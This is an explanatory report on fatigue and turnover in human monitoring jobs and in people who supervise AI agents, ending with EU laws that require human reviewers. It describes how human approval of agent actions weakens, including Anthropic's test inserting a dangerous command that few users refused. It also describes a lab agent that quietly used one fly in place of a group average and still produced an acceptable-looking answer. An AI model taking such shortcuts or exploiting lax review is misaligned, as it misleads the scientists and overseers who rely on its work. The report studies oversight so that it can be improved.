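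But a raise can reduce departures without making officers any more satisfied with the job. The commentary also relies on GAO's analysis of screeners' complaints from before the 2023 raise. The claim about poor performers is worth testing. Airports already score officers on fictional threats, so TSA could compare the scores of officers who left with those of officers who stayed, before and after the raise.

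None of these pay studies measured exhaustion before and after the change. They support the view that pay affects quitting, but provide almost no evidence on whether better-paid watchers feel better. At the drone squadrons, the shortage of sensor operators grew from under 10 percent in 2016 to 28 percent in 2019, so those who stayed for the money may well have had more work.

### When the schedule changes within one job

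In 2005 the Predator pilots in one squadron changed shifts every week. They worked five days, had one off, worked five more and had three off. After researchers found high levels of fatigue, the squadron moved to a monthly rotation of six days on and three off. *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 66 pilots and sensor operators a year later and found that fatigue had not fallen.

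The schedule change was small, so this result may not mean that schedules matter less than people think. Pilots went from working 71 percent of days, or ten in every 14, to 67 percent. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, while the Air Force standard was 12. Tvaryanas and colleagues concluded that the main problem was this shortage of people, which left no room for more days off. Sensor operators had rotated shifts every three months, so if they moved to the same monthly rota, their shifts began to change more often. The survey was also anonymous, so the researchers could not follow individuals from one year to the next.

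Different outcomes had different predictors, even among these 66 people:

- Exhaustion was linked to having too little time for family, friends and recreation, and was higher among women.
- Mental fatigue was linked to poor sleep, more months of shift work and being a pilot rather than a sensor operator.
- High daytime sleepiness was linked to more months of shift work, napping on duty and higher overall fatigue.

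Tvaryanas and colleagues suggest that pilots' higher mental fatigue may come from long periods of vigilance, which would support the task explanation. These findings are tentative because the researchers tested many variables in a small sample. About 40 percent of the crew members said they had a moderate or high chance of falling asleep in the control station during a very boring period, but their answers probably depend on both boredom and lack of sleep.

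Evidence from other jobs suggests more clearly than this study that schedules affect sleepiness. Ships' officers in simulators were sleepier when they alternated six-hour watches with six hours off, although they also worked more hours. Controllers were slowest on midnight shifts. A fair test of a new rota would need enough extra staff to make the rota work.

### When the load changes within a shift

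Comparing the same person at different points in a shift holds pay and rank constant. Thompson and colleagues tested 28 drone crew members in Nevada before and after shifts in 2005. Mood, alertness and performance worsened over day, evening and night shifts. In a short simulated manoeuvre, the pilots' airspeed errors nearly tripled after a shift, although they held their altitude slightly better. Crew members found the work at least moderately boring, and those who were more bored reacted more slowly.

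But someone at the end of a shift has also been awake for eight more hours, and almost any job might have the same effect. Thompson and colleagues did not test the participants' coworkers in other jobs. They also couldn't separate the effects of the job from those of the shift schedule, because all the pilots were on the fast rotation and all the sensor operators were on the slow one.

Comparing busy and quiet periods is more informative. European air traffic controllers were more likely to be critically fatigued after monotonous traffic, while heavy traffic made no significant difference. Airport screeners who worked longer sessions at the X-ray screen did not report more distress. These results are compatible if the problem is passive fatigue, because screeners are rarely idle.

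Quiet periods often fall at night, when people are sleepy anyway, which weakens the evidence from them. This evidence is still the best sign that the task itself adds to the strain, mainly through sleepiness and fatigue during the shift. It is not known whether the effect builds up into exhaustion over months.

### A study that could separate the causes

The ideal setting is a workplace where the same people can do both watching and other work, such as a large refinery with enough operators who can work both at the console and outside. The company would randomly assign operators to console or outside work for four months, then swap them. It would also randomly choose some teams for a rota with fewer nights in a row and more rest, and hire enough people to cover it. Pay, rank and managers would stay the same. The results would fill all four columns of the table of invented scores.

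Each outcome needs its own measure:

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Sleepiness | Ratings every two hours, and wrist monitors that record sleep |
| Disengagement | Eye tracking, and responses to harmless test signals |
| Exhaustion | Maslach's questionnaire at the start and end of each period |
| Quitting | Personnel records for two years, including moves off shift work, and interviews with those who leave |

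Working outside has its own strains, such as heat, noise and climbing ladders, which could hide the effect of watching. The company could reduce this problem by giving some console operators extra duties that keep them involved with the plant and comparing them with those who only monitor.

The study would have to be fairly large. In the survey by Ouma and colleagues, active-duty crews scored about three points higher for exhaustion than Guard and Reserve crews, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about eight points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point difference between two rotas, researchers would need about 220 people. They would need about 900 to detect an interaction of the same size, and more because people on the same team influence one another. Comparing console work with outside work would take fewer people, because each operator would do both.

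Turnover would have to be studied differently, because detecting a fall in the annual rate from 15 to 10 percent takes nearly 700 people in each group, more than most refineries could provide. An employer the size of TSA could do it by offering a retention bonus at randomly chosen airports a year before the others, while keeping officers' duties and rotas the same. It could also measure exhaustion at both sets of airports to find out whether the officers who stayed for the money were any less worn out.

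## People who supervise AI tools and agents at work

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or searching the web, and someone usually has to supervise it. Most of the supervisors researchers have studied are software developers, scientists and office workers who also have other work to do, unlike a ship's officer alone on a night watch. But supervision can take up much of the week. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

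### Four kinds of supervision

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a payment system. The agent may ask for permission before it changes a file or runs a command. The developer may instead let it run, start two more agents on other tasks, and glance between them to see whether any has gone wrong. If it's unclear which of two fixes the developer wants, an agent may stop and ask. At the end, the developer reads the changed code and decides whether to accept it.

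| Task | Kind of work | Closest older job |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's steps | High-volume review | X-ray screener |
| Watching several agents run | Passive monitoring, if they seldom need help | Plant operator on a quiet shift |
| Checking finished output | High-volume review, with minutes or hours per item | X-ray screener, loosely |
| Answering escalations | Waiting or constant interruption, depending on the rate | Remote assistant of self-driving cars |

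The strain probably differs between these tasks. Someone who reads agents' code all day is more likely to suffer from overload, whereas someone who watches agents that rarely fail is more likely to suffer from boredom or passive fatigue.

Developers seem to do little continuous watching. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely monitored agents in real time. The developers split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly, and some treated an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ. Agents can also now work alone for longer. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest sessions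 without supervision had passed 40 minutes, which gives users more time to either watch or do something else.

### Hundreds of requests for approval

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that to judge an agent's request properly, a person has to know the task, follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee side effects. The request itself may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session.

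Anthropic tested how well people check these requests by replacing the text of one request, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the user approved it. Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

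This drop looks like a vigilance decrement, but some of it may come from differences between people, since those who approve everything without reading would reach 50 requests sooner. The low rate at the start suggests that automation complacency or the rarity of dangerous requests matters more than time on the task. Airport screeners catch about 86 percent of fictional threats, but they are trained for the work and know that their employer tests them.

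Anthropic published the result while promoting auto mode, in which software decides whether an action is safe, so the company had a reason to present human approval as ineffective. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the gap between it and human approval is too large for a modest bias to explain.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which can happen without their feeling tired. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the likely consequences. Someone who approves requests quickly may be worn out, or may have decided that the files in a test folder don't need protecting.

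Many users gradually stop approving individual steps. According to Anthropic data summarised by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, new users let Claude Code act without asking in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still supervising it, but in a way that is closer to monitoring than to reviewing each step. The spread of auto mode will probably lead more people to do the same.

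Rules written in advance may not safely replace approvals. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote themselves blocked fewer unwanted actions than either step-by-step approval or automated review.

### Checking finished work

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study talked most about reviewing code after an agent had finished. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. An agent may also change other parts of the code when it corrects a mistake, so the developers felt they had to review everything again, which means reading 2,000 lines if a 400-line change takes five attempts.

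There is some evidence that people check less as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on individual lines. They also took much longer to complete a review, which the researchers attribute to a growing queue. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period.

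The researchers interpret this as habituation under a growing workload. The change tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so better agents alone don't explain it, and the typical code change didn't get smaller. But reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions, which would lead to better code that needs fewer comments. The data don't include any measure of fatigue or stress.

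Careful checking can take longer than the task seems to justify. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the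 agent had worked.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. An agent that overlooks this difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a plausible graph. The scientists look for simple visual signs of trouble, such as left and right legs that don't alternate.

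This laboratory's team does work that is closer to expert inspection than to continuous watching. Passi and Singh did not measure strain or turnover, but they argue that employers should give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop an agent, because otherwise supervisors take the blame for failures they could not prevent. A remote assistant who advises a self-driving car but can't brake it is in a similar position to a supervisor who can't stop an agent.

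The pressure may be greater for reviewers who receive other people's AI-generated work. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Mary Tate and Haibo Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations. Tate and Yang say report writers used to do about 80 percent of the work and expert reviewers 20 percent, but AI has roughly reversed these shares. A writer can now generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while the reviewer still needs hours to correct it. If a review takes four hours, one writer working without a pause could keep eight to 16 reviewers busy.

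Some experts who review AI's work "let it go" when they can't keep up. Tate and Yang report burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover among these experts, but give no figures. They also warn that the juniors who replace them may trust AI more and approve its work faster. If so, the review queue would shrink after the experts left, and a manager might think the problem was solved.

### The "brain fry" survey

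The most widely reported figures on strain come from a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, conducted by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and a co-author at the University of California, Riverside. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* announced the results in March 2026. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, the researchers asked whether workers had ever had mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools excessively, "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14 percent said yes.

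| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Workers whose AI use needed a lot of oversight | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
| Workers who reported brain fry | 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of others |
| Workers who used AI to replace repetitive tasks | 15% lower burnout scores |

The 14 percent figure doesn't show how many people are regularly exhausted, because the question was whether this had ever happened, and a single bad afternoon is enough for a yes. The question also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge whether AI, rather than a deadline or a poor night's sleep, had made them tired. The separate ratings of effort, fatigue and overload are more useful because they allow comparisons between people with different amounts of oversight.

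But "oversight" covered different kinds of work. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, describes it as how much direct monitoring the AI tools needed, such as supervising several agents. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting AI-generated text as an example of high oversight. The results therefore can't show whether people found watching or reading more tiring.

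Intention to quit was nine percentage points higher among respondents who reported brain fry than among those who did not. At most about 208 respondents reported it, so the gap corresponds to roughly 19 people. The gap is probably not due to chance, but the true difference could plausibly be from two to 16 points. Intention to quit is also a poor guide to how many people will leave. Brain fry may make people want to quit, or an overloaded job may cause both.

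All the answers came from one questionnaire, so common-method bias could inflate these links. Employers may also give people with demanding jobs more AI tools to supervise. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that 26 percent of marketing staff had experienced brain fry, compared with 6 percent of legal staff. It also notes that BCG advises companies on adopting AI. This could bias the survey in either direction, since a consultancy can gain both from making AI attractive to clients and from identifying a problem it can help them solve.

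People who handed repetitive tasks to AI had lower burnout but, according to the CHRO Association, not lower mental fatigue. Removing dull work might make a job feel more worthwhile while leaving a day full of harder decisions, so burnout could fall without the worker feeling less tired. The survey can't establish this, because people with more control over their jobs may find it easier to choose which tasks to hand over, and that control may itself explain their lower burnout.

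### Evidence from longer studies

Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with 200 employees from April to December 2025. Ye regularly watched people work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. Employees took on more kinds of work, sent instructions to AI tools during lunch and in the evening, and sometimes ran several agents at once.

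Ye told Laura Counts, of Berkeley's business school, that people described momentum and new abilities while using AI, but felt busier and more stretched when they thought about their work as a whole. This suggests that a survey taken right after a session could miss some of the strain. The company had not required anyone to use AI, so the extra work seemed to come partly from employees' own enthusiasm.

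Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, recognised the pattern. He works on two or three projects in parallel and finds that his mental energy for the day is almost gone after an hour or two. His account and the Berkeley study both describe overload, which has little in common with a plant operator's uneventful night shift. Without a comparison company, it is hard to know how much of the strain AI caused.

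For *From Gains to Strains*, Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2025) surveyed 442 software professionals using the job demands-resources model. AI adoption was associated with higher burnout through heavier workloads and more pressure from employers. Burnout was lower among people who had more control over their work and more time to learn the tools. But one of the four statements used to measure burnout was about job security, so a developer who fears being replaced by AI could get a higher burnout score without being exhausted.

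None of these researchers counted how many AI supervisors left. The Berkeley researchers warned that heavier work could lead to more turnover, according to Scientific American, but did not report a rise. Any count would have to exclude layoffs, because employers may be cutting jobs for the same reason they are introducing agents. One manager told Tate and Yang of a goal to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

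### Security analysts

Security operations analysts have supervised automated systems for much longer. Software scans an organisation's computers and networks and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. An analyst identifies the machine and user involved, decides whether the threat is real, and deals with it or passes it to a more senior team.

*Humans Are Dynamic* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) describes the four years of fieldwork behind the researchers' 2015 model of analyst burnout. Computer science students, whom the researchers had trained in anthropology, took jobs in security centres at universities and companies. They expected urgent investigations but were bored within weeks.

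The first student had to search 70 gigabytes of log data a day to trace infected machines. He had at least 15 cases a day and each took about ten minutes, so the searches took at least two and a half hours. They required intense concentration but no creativity, and within a few weeks he was frustrated and "burned out". That is too soon for burnout in the usual sense, a response to chronic stress, but his experience shows how a person can be bored while working hard.

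Sundaramurthy and colleagues blame burnout mainly on how managers ran the centres. Analysts often lacked access to the systems they needed, so they passed difficult cases on. Managers counted the cases each analyst closed, which discouraged slow investigations. The analysts then had few chances to develop the skills that would have earned them more access. Over time, they came to feel that they achieved nothing, and the repetition exhausted them.

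The researchers built a tool that collected the basic facts automatically and cut each search from ten minutes to ten seconds. Fifteen cases then take two and a half minutes instead of two and a half hours, which leaves time for more interesting investigations. But when a manager saw how easy the tool was, he also gave the work to a compliance analyst who had not been hired for it. The analyst found the tool too technical, and the researchers had to redesign it. They did not report burnout scores from before and after, so the benefit to analysts' wellbeing is plausible but unmeasured.

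Other research only partly supports the idea that too many false alarms cause burnout. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) cites studies that attribute burnout to false alarms, workload and poor support from managers. But it also cites a study by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not see false alarms as a main problem and complained more about managers' focus on metrics. *Cyber Exodus* (2026) reports that, among people who respond to security incidents, unpredictable timing is a leading source of stress, and that poor sleep is associated with burnout.

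Burnout figures for cybersecurity are high but vary. *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* (Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) puts burnout at 71 percent among practitioners in security centres and reports that 24 percent plan to leave the field entirely. *Cyber Exodus* cites a study of 50 security practitioners in which 44 percent reported severe stress and burnout. These figures don't share a common questionnaire and cutoff, so they can't show whether analysts are worse off than other office workers.

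*A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (2025) describes a study in which the US National Security Agency interviewed former cyber operators, all of whom had left the agency, and says that burnout has led to high turnover. The study avoids survivor bias but leaves out people who stayed, who might have been just as burned out. The operators also carried out high-risk missions under limits on pay, so their reasons for leaving may not apply to someone who sorts alerts.

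### Comparison with the older jobs

AI supervision varies so much that it resembles different occupations in different respects.

| Feature | Older watching jobs | Supervising AI |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | From several bags a minute to hours without a ship | From hundreds of requests a session to a long run with none |
| Time to act | About two seconds in a self-driving car, often minutes at sea | As long as needed if the agent waits, perhaps seconds if it doesn't |
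| Authority to stop | Plant operators can shut down, CCTV operators mostly report | Developers can usually stop their own agents, other reviewers may not be able to |
| Pay | From near the US minimum wage to nearly three times the median | Good for most developers, little published for other reviewers |
| Other duties | Few for a safety driver, more for a screener | Usually many |
| Feedback | Regular for screeners, rare for CCTV operators | Quick when a software test fails, late or absent for subtle errors |

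As in other watching jobs, people who supervise AI are likely to check less when problems are rare, and Anthropic's test suggests that they already do. Employers could adapt the method airports use by inserting harmless test requests and telling reviewers immediately whether they caught them. Like the airports' fictional threats, these tests might not prepare reviewers for an unfamiliar failure.

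The danger of staffing for an average workload should carry over too. If ten agents each ask one question an hour, their supervisor gets a question every six minutes on average. But if all ten depend on a database that fails, they may all stop at once, just as one broken pump can set off hundreds of alarms in a refinery. BCG's researchers want employers to limit how many agents each person oversees, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). A limit could prevent the worst overload, but it is as crude as the rule of 16 images for CCTV operators, because three agents that constantly need decisions can be more work than 20 that don't.

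Other duties may make people worse at noticing failures, as they did in Molloy and Parasuraman's flight simulation. A developer who writes a report while three agents run has more to do than a safety driver and less attention left to monitor the agents.

The findings on pay are less likely to apply to developers, who usually earn more than they would at a fast-food restaurant. They could apply to people hired on low wages to approve agents' actions all day.

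Supervising AI agents doesn't have to disrupt sleep, since an agent that needs approval at three in the morning can often wait until nine. But if the agent runs something that can't stop overnight, such as a payment system, the employer may need a night shift. Supervisors on that shift would face the same sleep loss as controllers or plant operators, and might have just as little to do.

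## Human reviewers required by law: whether the posts can be staffed

Developers who supervise coding agents can mostly arrange the work to suit themselves. Other people review automated decisions because European law requires it, for instance when software ranks job applicants or a delivery company wants to close a courier's account. Employers may have no other use for these reviewers, and so have a reason to hire as few as possible.

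### What the laws ask of the reviewer

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit and welfare benefits, between their makers and the organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires makers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Makers must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much.

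The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A bank that buys loan software would have to pick a clerk who understands lending and let that clerk reject the software's score.

When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone may act on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those are some of the most likely uses, so the exemption could cover many matches.

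These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will now apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

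Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person consents, a contract requires the decision, or the law permits it. Even when an exception applies, the person may have a right to human intervention. According to Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and active, so a clerk who approves everything unread probably doesn't satisfy the rule.

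In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber about €825 million for unlawful automated decisions about drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The regulator's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber has appealed.

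Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users complain when an online platform removes a post or suspends an account. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint. Software can do much of the work but can't decide alone.

The Platform Work Directive, which covers couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps, has the most detailed rules for reviewers. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. Platforms must also have "sufficient human resources" for oversight and may not dismiss or discipline overseers for doing their job.

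That last protection gives reviewers more control, which should reduce strain according to Karasek's model, but it may be hard to enforce. When a platform worker presents facts that suggest a retaliatory dismissal, the platform has to prove it had another reason. The directive doesn't extend this rule to reviewers, so they may have to prove retaliation themselves unless national law helps them.

| Law | What the reviewer must have or be able to do | Limits on the reviewer's workload | Date |
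|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority, support; power to overrule and stop | None | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A meaningful part in the decision | None | In force since 2018 |
| DSA, Article 20 | Appropriate qualifications | None | In force for all covered platforms since 2024 |
| Platform Work Directive | Competence, training, authority; protection from dismissal | "Sufficient" staff, with no number | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

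### Four countries met the deadline

Only four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, had put the Platform Work Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that about ten others had finished consultations or published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws giving platform workers an employment status.

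The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only three countries, and Lithuania was not among them. They found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's top court can fine countries that are late, as it fined Germany €34 million over a whistleblower directive.

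In the other 23 countries, overseers may therefore have to wait for the directive to protect them from dismissal. Drivers and couriers there still have their rights under the GDPR, which applies directly, so platforms already need some reviewers.

### What the laws leave out

None of these laws limits how long a reviewer may watch or how many cases one person may handle, and none sets how often reviewers must have a break or what they are paid. The AI Act explicitly leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources for oversight. By contrast, EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, American air traffic controllers must have ten hours off between shifts, and international rules set minimum rest for ships' officers.

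General labour law in the EU caps reviewers' average working week at 48 hours, guarantees them 11 hours of rest a day, and requires employers to plan breaks or changes of activity for people who work at screens. But it doesn't stop an employer from giving a reviewer 400 cases a day. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to assess the risks that their software poses to the mental health of couriers and drivers, but not to that of the people who review the software's decisions.

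Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. In a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the legal scholar Johann Laux said that the AI Act's oversight rules were delayed because standards were lacking, and that an international standard on human oversight was far from complete. Standards writers could use the extra time to set limits on caseload, although they have less evidence than was available for the fatigue rules for pilots or controllers.

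### How many people one seat takes

A year has 8,760 hours, so if each person works 1,700 hours, keeping one seat filled day and night takes about 5.2 people. If each person may watch for only two thirds of their working time, as when a screener spends 20 minutes on images and then 10 on other duties, the seat needs about 7.7 people.

The employer also has to replace people who leave. The table assumes that each new reviewer trains for six months on full pay and that nobody leaves during training.

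| Annual turnover | Where the rate comes from | Replacements a year | In training at any time | Total on the payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | An example, slightly below TSA officers' rate in 2022 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| 18.7% | San Francisco screeners after their raise | 1.4 | 0.7 | 8.5 |
| 94.7% | San Francisco screeners before their raise | 7.3 | 3.7 | 11.4 |
| 126% | Large US airports in the late 1990s | 9.7 | 4.9 | 12.6 |

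The post is expensive but easy enough to staff at 15 percent turnover, when the employer needs about one new recruit a year. At 126 percent, the employer needs nearly ten recruits a year for that single post, and almost five of its paid staff are still learning the job.

Better pay would recover part of its cost by reducing turnover. If a raise cut turnover from 94.7 to 18.7 percent, as in San Francisco, the employer would need 8.5 people instead of 11.4 and could pay each about 35 percent more for the same money. San Francisco's screeners got 55 percent more, and lower training costs would not quite cover a raise that large. With shorter training, the saving would be smaller.

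Most legally required reviewers don't need to work at night, because reviewing a rejected loan or a suspended account can usually wait until morning. A seat that is open eight hours a day, five days a week, needs only 1.2 people, or 1.8 with the two-thirds limit. An organisation that matches faces around the clock needs 7.7 people per seat. If two people must confirm each match and both seats must always be filled, it needs about 15.5 people before allowing for turnover.

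### Minutes per case

The number of people needed to review files depends mainly on how long each case takes. If a delivery platform gets 1,000 requests for review a week, and a proper review with a written answer takes 45 minutes, that is 750 hours of work a week, enough for 23 people working 1,700 hours a year each.

If the platform hires 18 reviewers, they can complete about 785 reviews a week, and the queue grows by 215. After a little over seven weeks, new requests will wait more than two weeks, which breaks the directive's deadline. The platform can avoid this without hiring anyone else by telling reviewers to spend 35 minutes on each case instead of 45. Because an inspector can easily check the deadline but not the quality of the reviews, an understaffed platform has an incentive to shorten them.

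Few public figures show how long such reviewers spend on a case. Under the DSA, very large platforms must report how many people moderate content in each EU language. Platforms must also report the median time to decide a complaint, but this includes any wait in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. *Habituation at the Gate*, the 2026 study of code reviewers, comes closer to measuring the effect of workload, but no law required their reviews.

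A review required by law can be very brief. Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said its review system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that it reviewed these claims only after patients had received treatment.

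The system could be staffed only because the doctors spent almost no time on each review. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, about a third of one doctor's working time over two months. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours and require 88 doctors over the same period.

### Ben Green's objection and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they fail to help and also do harm. He says people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect, but the policies make flawed systems look safe, so agencies can adopt software they should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the reviewer instead of the agency or the software's maker.

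Evidence from other jobs supports the first part of his argument only under some conditions. Airport screeners caught a far larger share of planted threats than Anthropic's testers did, but screeners have training, regular feedback and a task with clear right answers. Someone who checks whether software has judged a job applicant fairly may have none of these.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that automation complacency makes better systems harder to supervise. The only direct remedy in Article 14 is to make reviewers aware of the problem. *Automation Bias and Errors*, an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (2000), suggests that awareness helps only partly. People trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid in a simulated flight, but were no better at noticing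 problems the aid had failed to report.

The claim that reviewers make bad systems look acceptable also has some support. Laux said in the podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. That trust is misplaced if the human can't catch errors.

Whether the mandate does net harm depends on what the organisation would do without it. If an agency would otherwise reject a flawed system, a weak reviewer does harm by helping it get approved. If the agency would use the system anyway, a weak reviewer who corrects a few mistakes is better than none. Green's argument is strongest for new government systems, which the agency can still reject.

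The argument is weaker for appeals. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. Workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but even if the true share cleared is only a quarter as large, wrong decisions are common among deactivations. A reviewer of appeals would then be looking for something common rather than rare, and even a fairly ordinary reviewer with enough time could restore many people's income.

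Laux accepts many of Green's worries but would redesign the oversight. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its oversight works and get public approval before it adopts the software.

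Some of Laux's principles would make the posts harder to staff. If periodic mandates limited each reviewer to a single two-year term, half the reviewers would leave every year even if they all liked the job. A round-the-clock seat would then need almost four replacements a year and have about two people in training. Letting good reviewers renew their terms would avoid much of this turnover.

In the podcast, Laux said that an employer can satisfy a checklist by handing a reviewer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and recording that it has given instructions. To learn whether the instructions work, somebody has to test the reviewer afterwards, which is slower and more expensive. He also warned against making reviewers scapegoats, citing Uber's safety driver in Tempe. He asked why anyone would design a job in which people get so bored, though he did not excuse the driver.

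### Remedies for reviewer posts

There is reasonable evidence that rotation and breaks help people who watch continuously, since a half-hour break restored performance in Mackworth's experiment. The evidence is weaker for people who judge a steady stream of items. Among airport screeners in a quiet room, longer sessions hurt detection only when images came quickly. Limiting cases per hour would therefore probably help reviewers with a queue of files more than limiting minutes at the screen.

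Mixed duties are likely to help if reviewers do the other work at a different time. The Swedish shuttle operators, who also drove ordinary buses and trams, reported little stress, although they still missed many glances. Extra work during the watch is riskier, as Molloy and Parasuraman's flight simulation showed. A benefits officer could review the software's decisions in the morning and interview claimants in the afternoon. This would also maintain the officer's skill at judging claims, which they need to disagree with the software.

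Paired review helps only to the extent that the two people judge independently. If each independently catches 60 percent of errors, together they catch 84 percent. If both trust the software, the second may catch only a fifth of what the first missed, so together they catch just 68 percent, at twice the cost of one reviewer. Skitka and colleagues found that teams of two missed unreported problems, and followed wrong advice, as often as people working alone. The AI Act sensibly requires two people to confirm a match separately, but an employer has to stop the second person from seeing the first one's answer.

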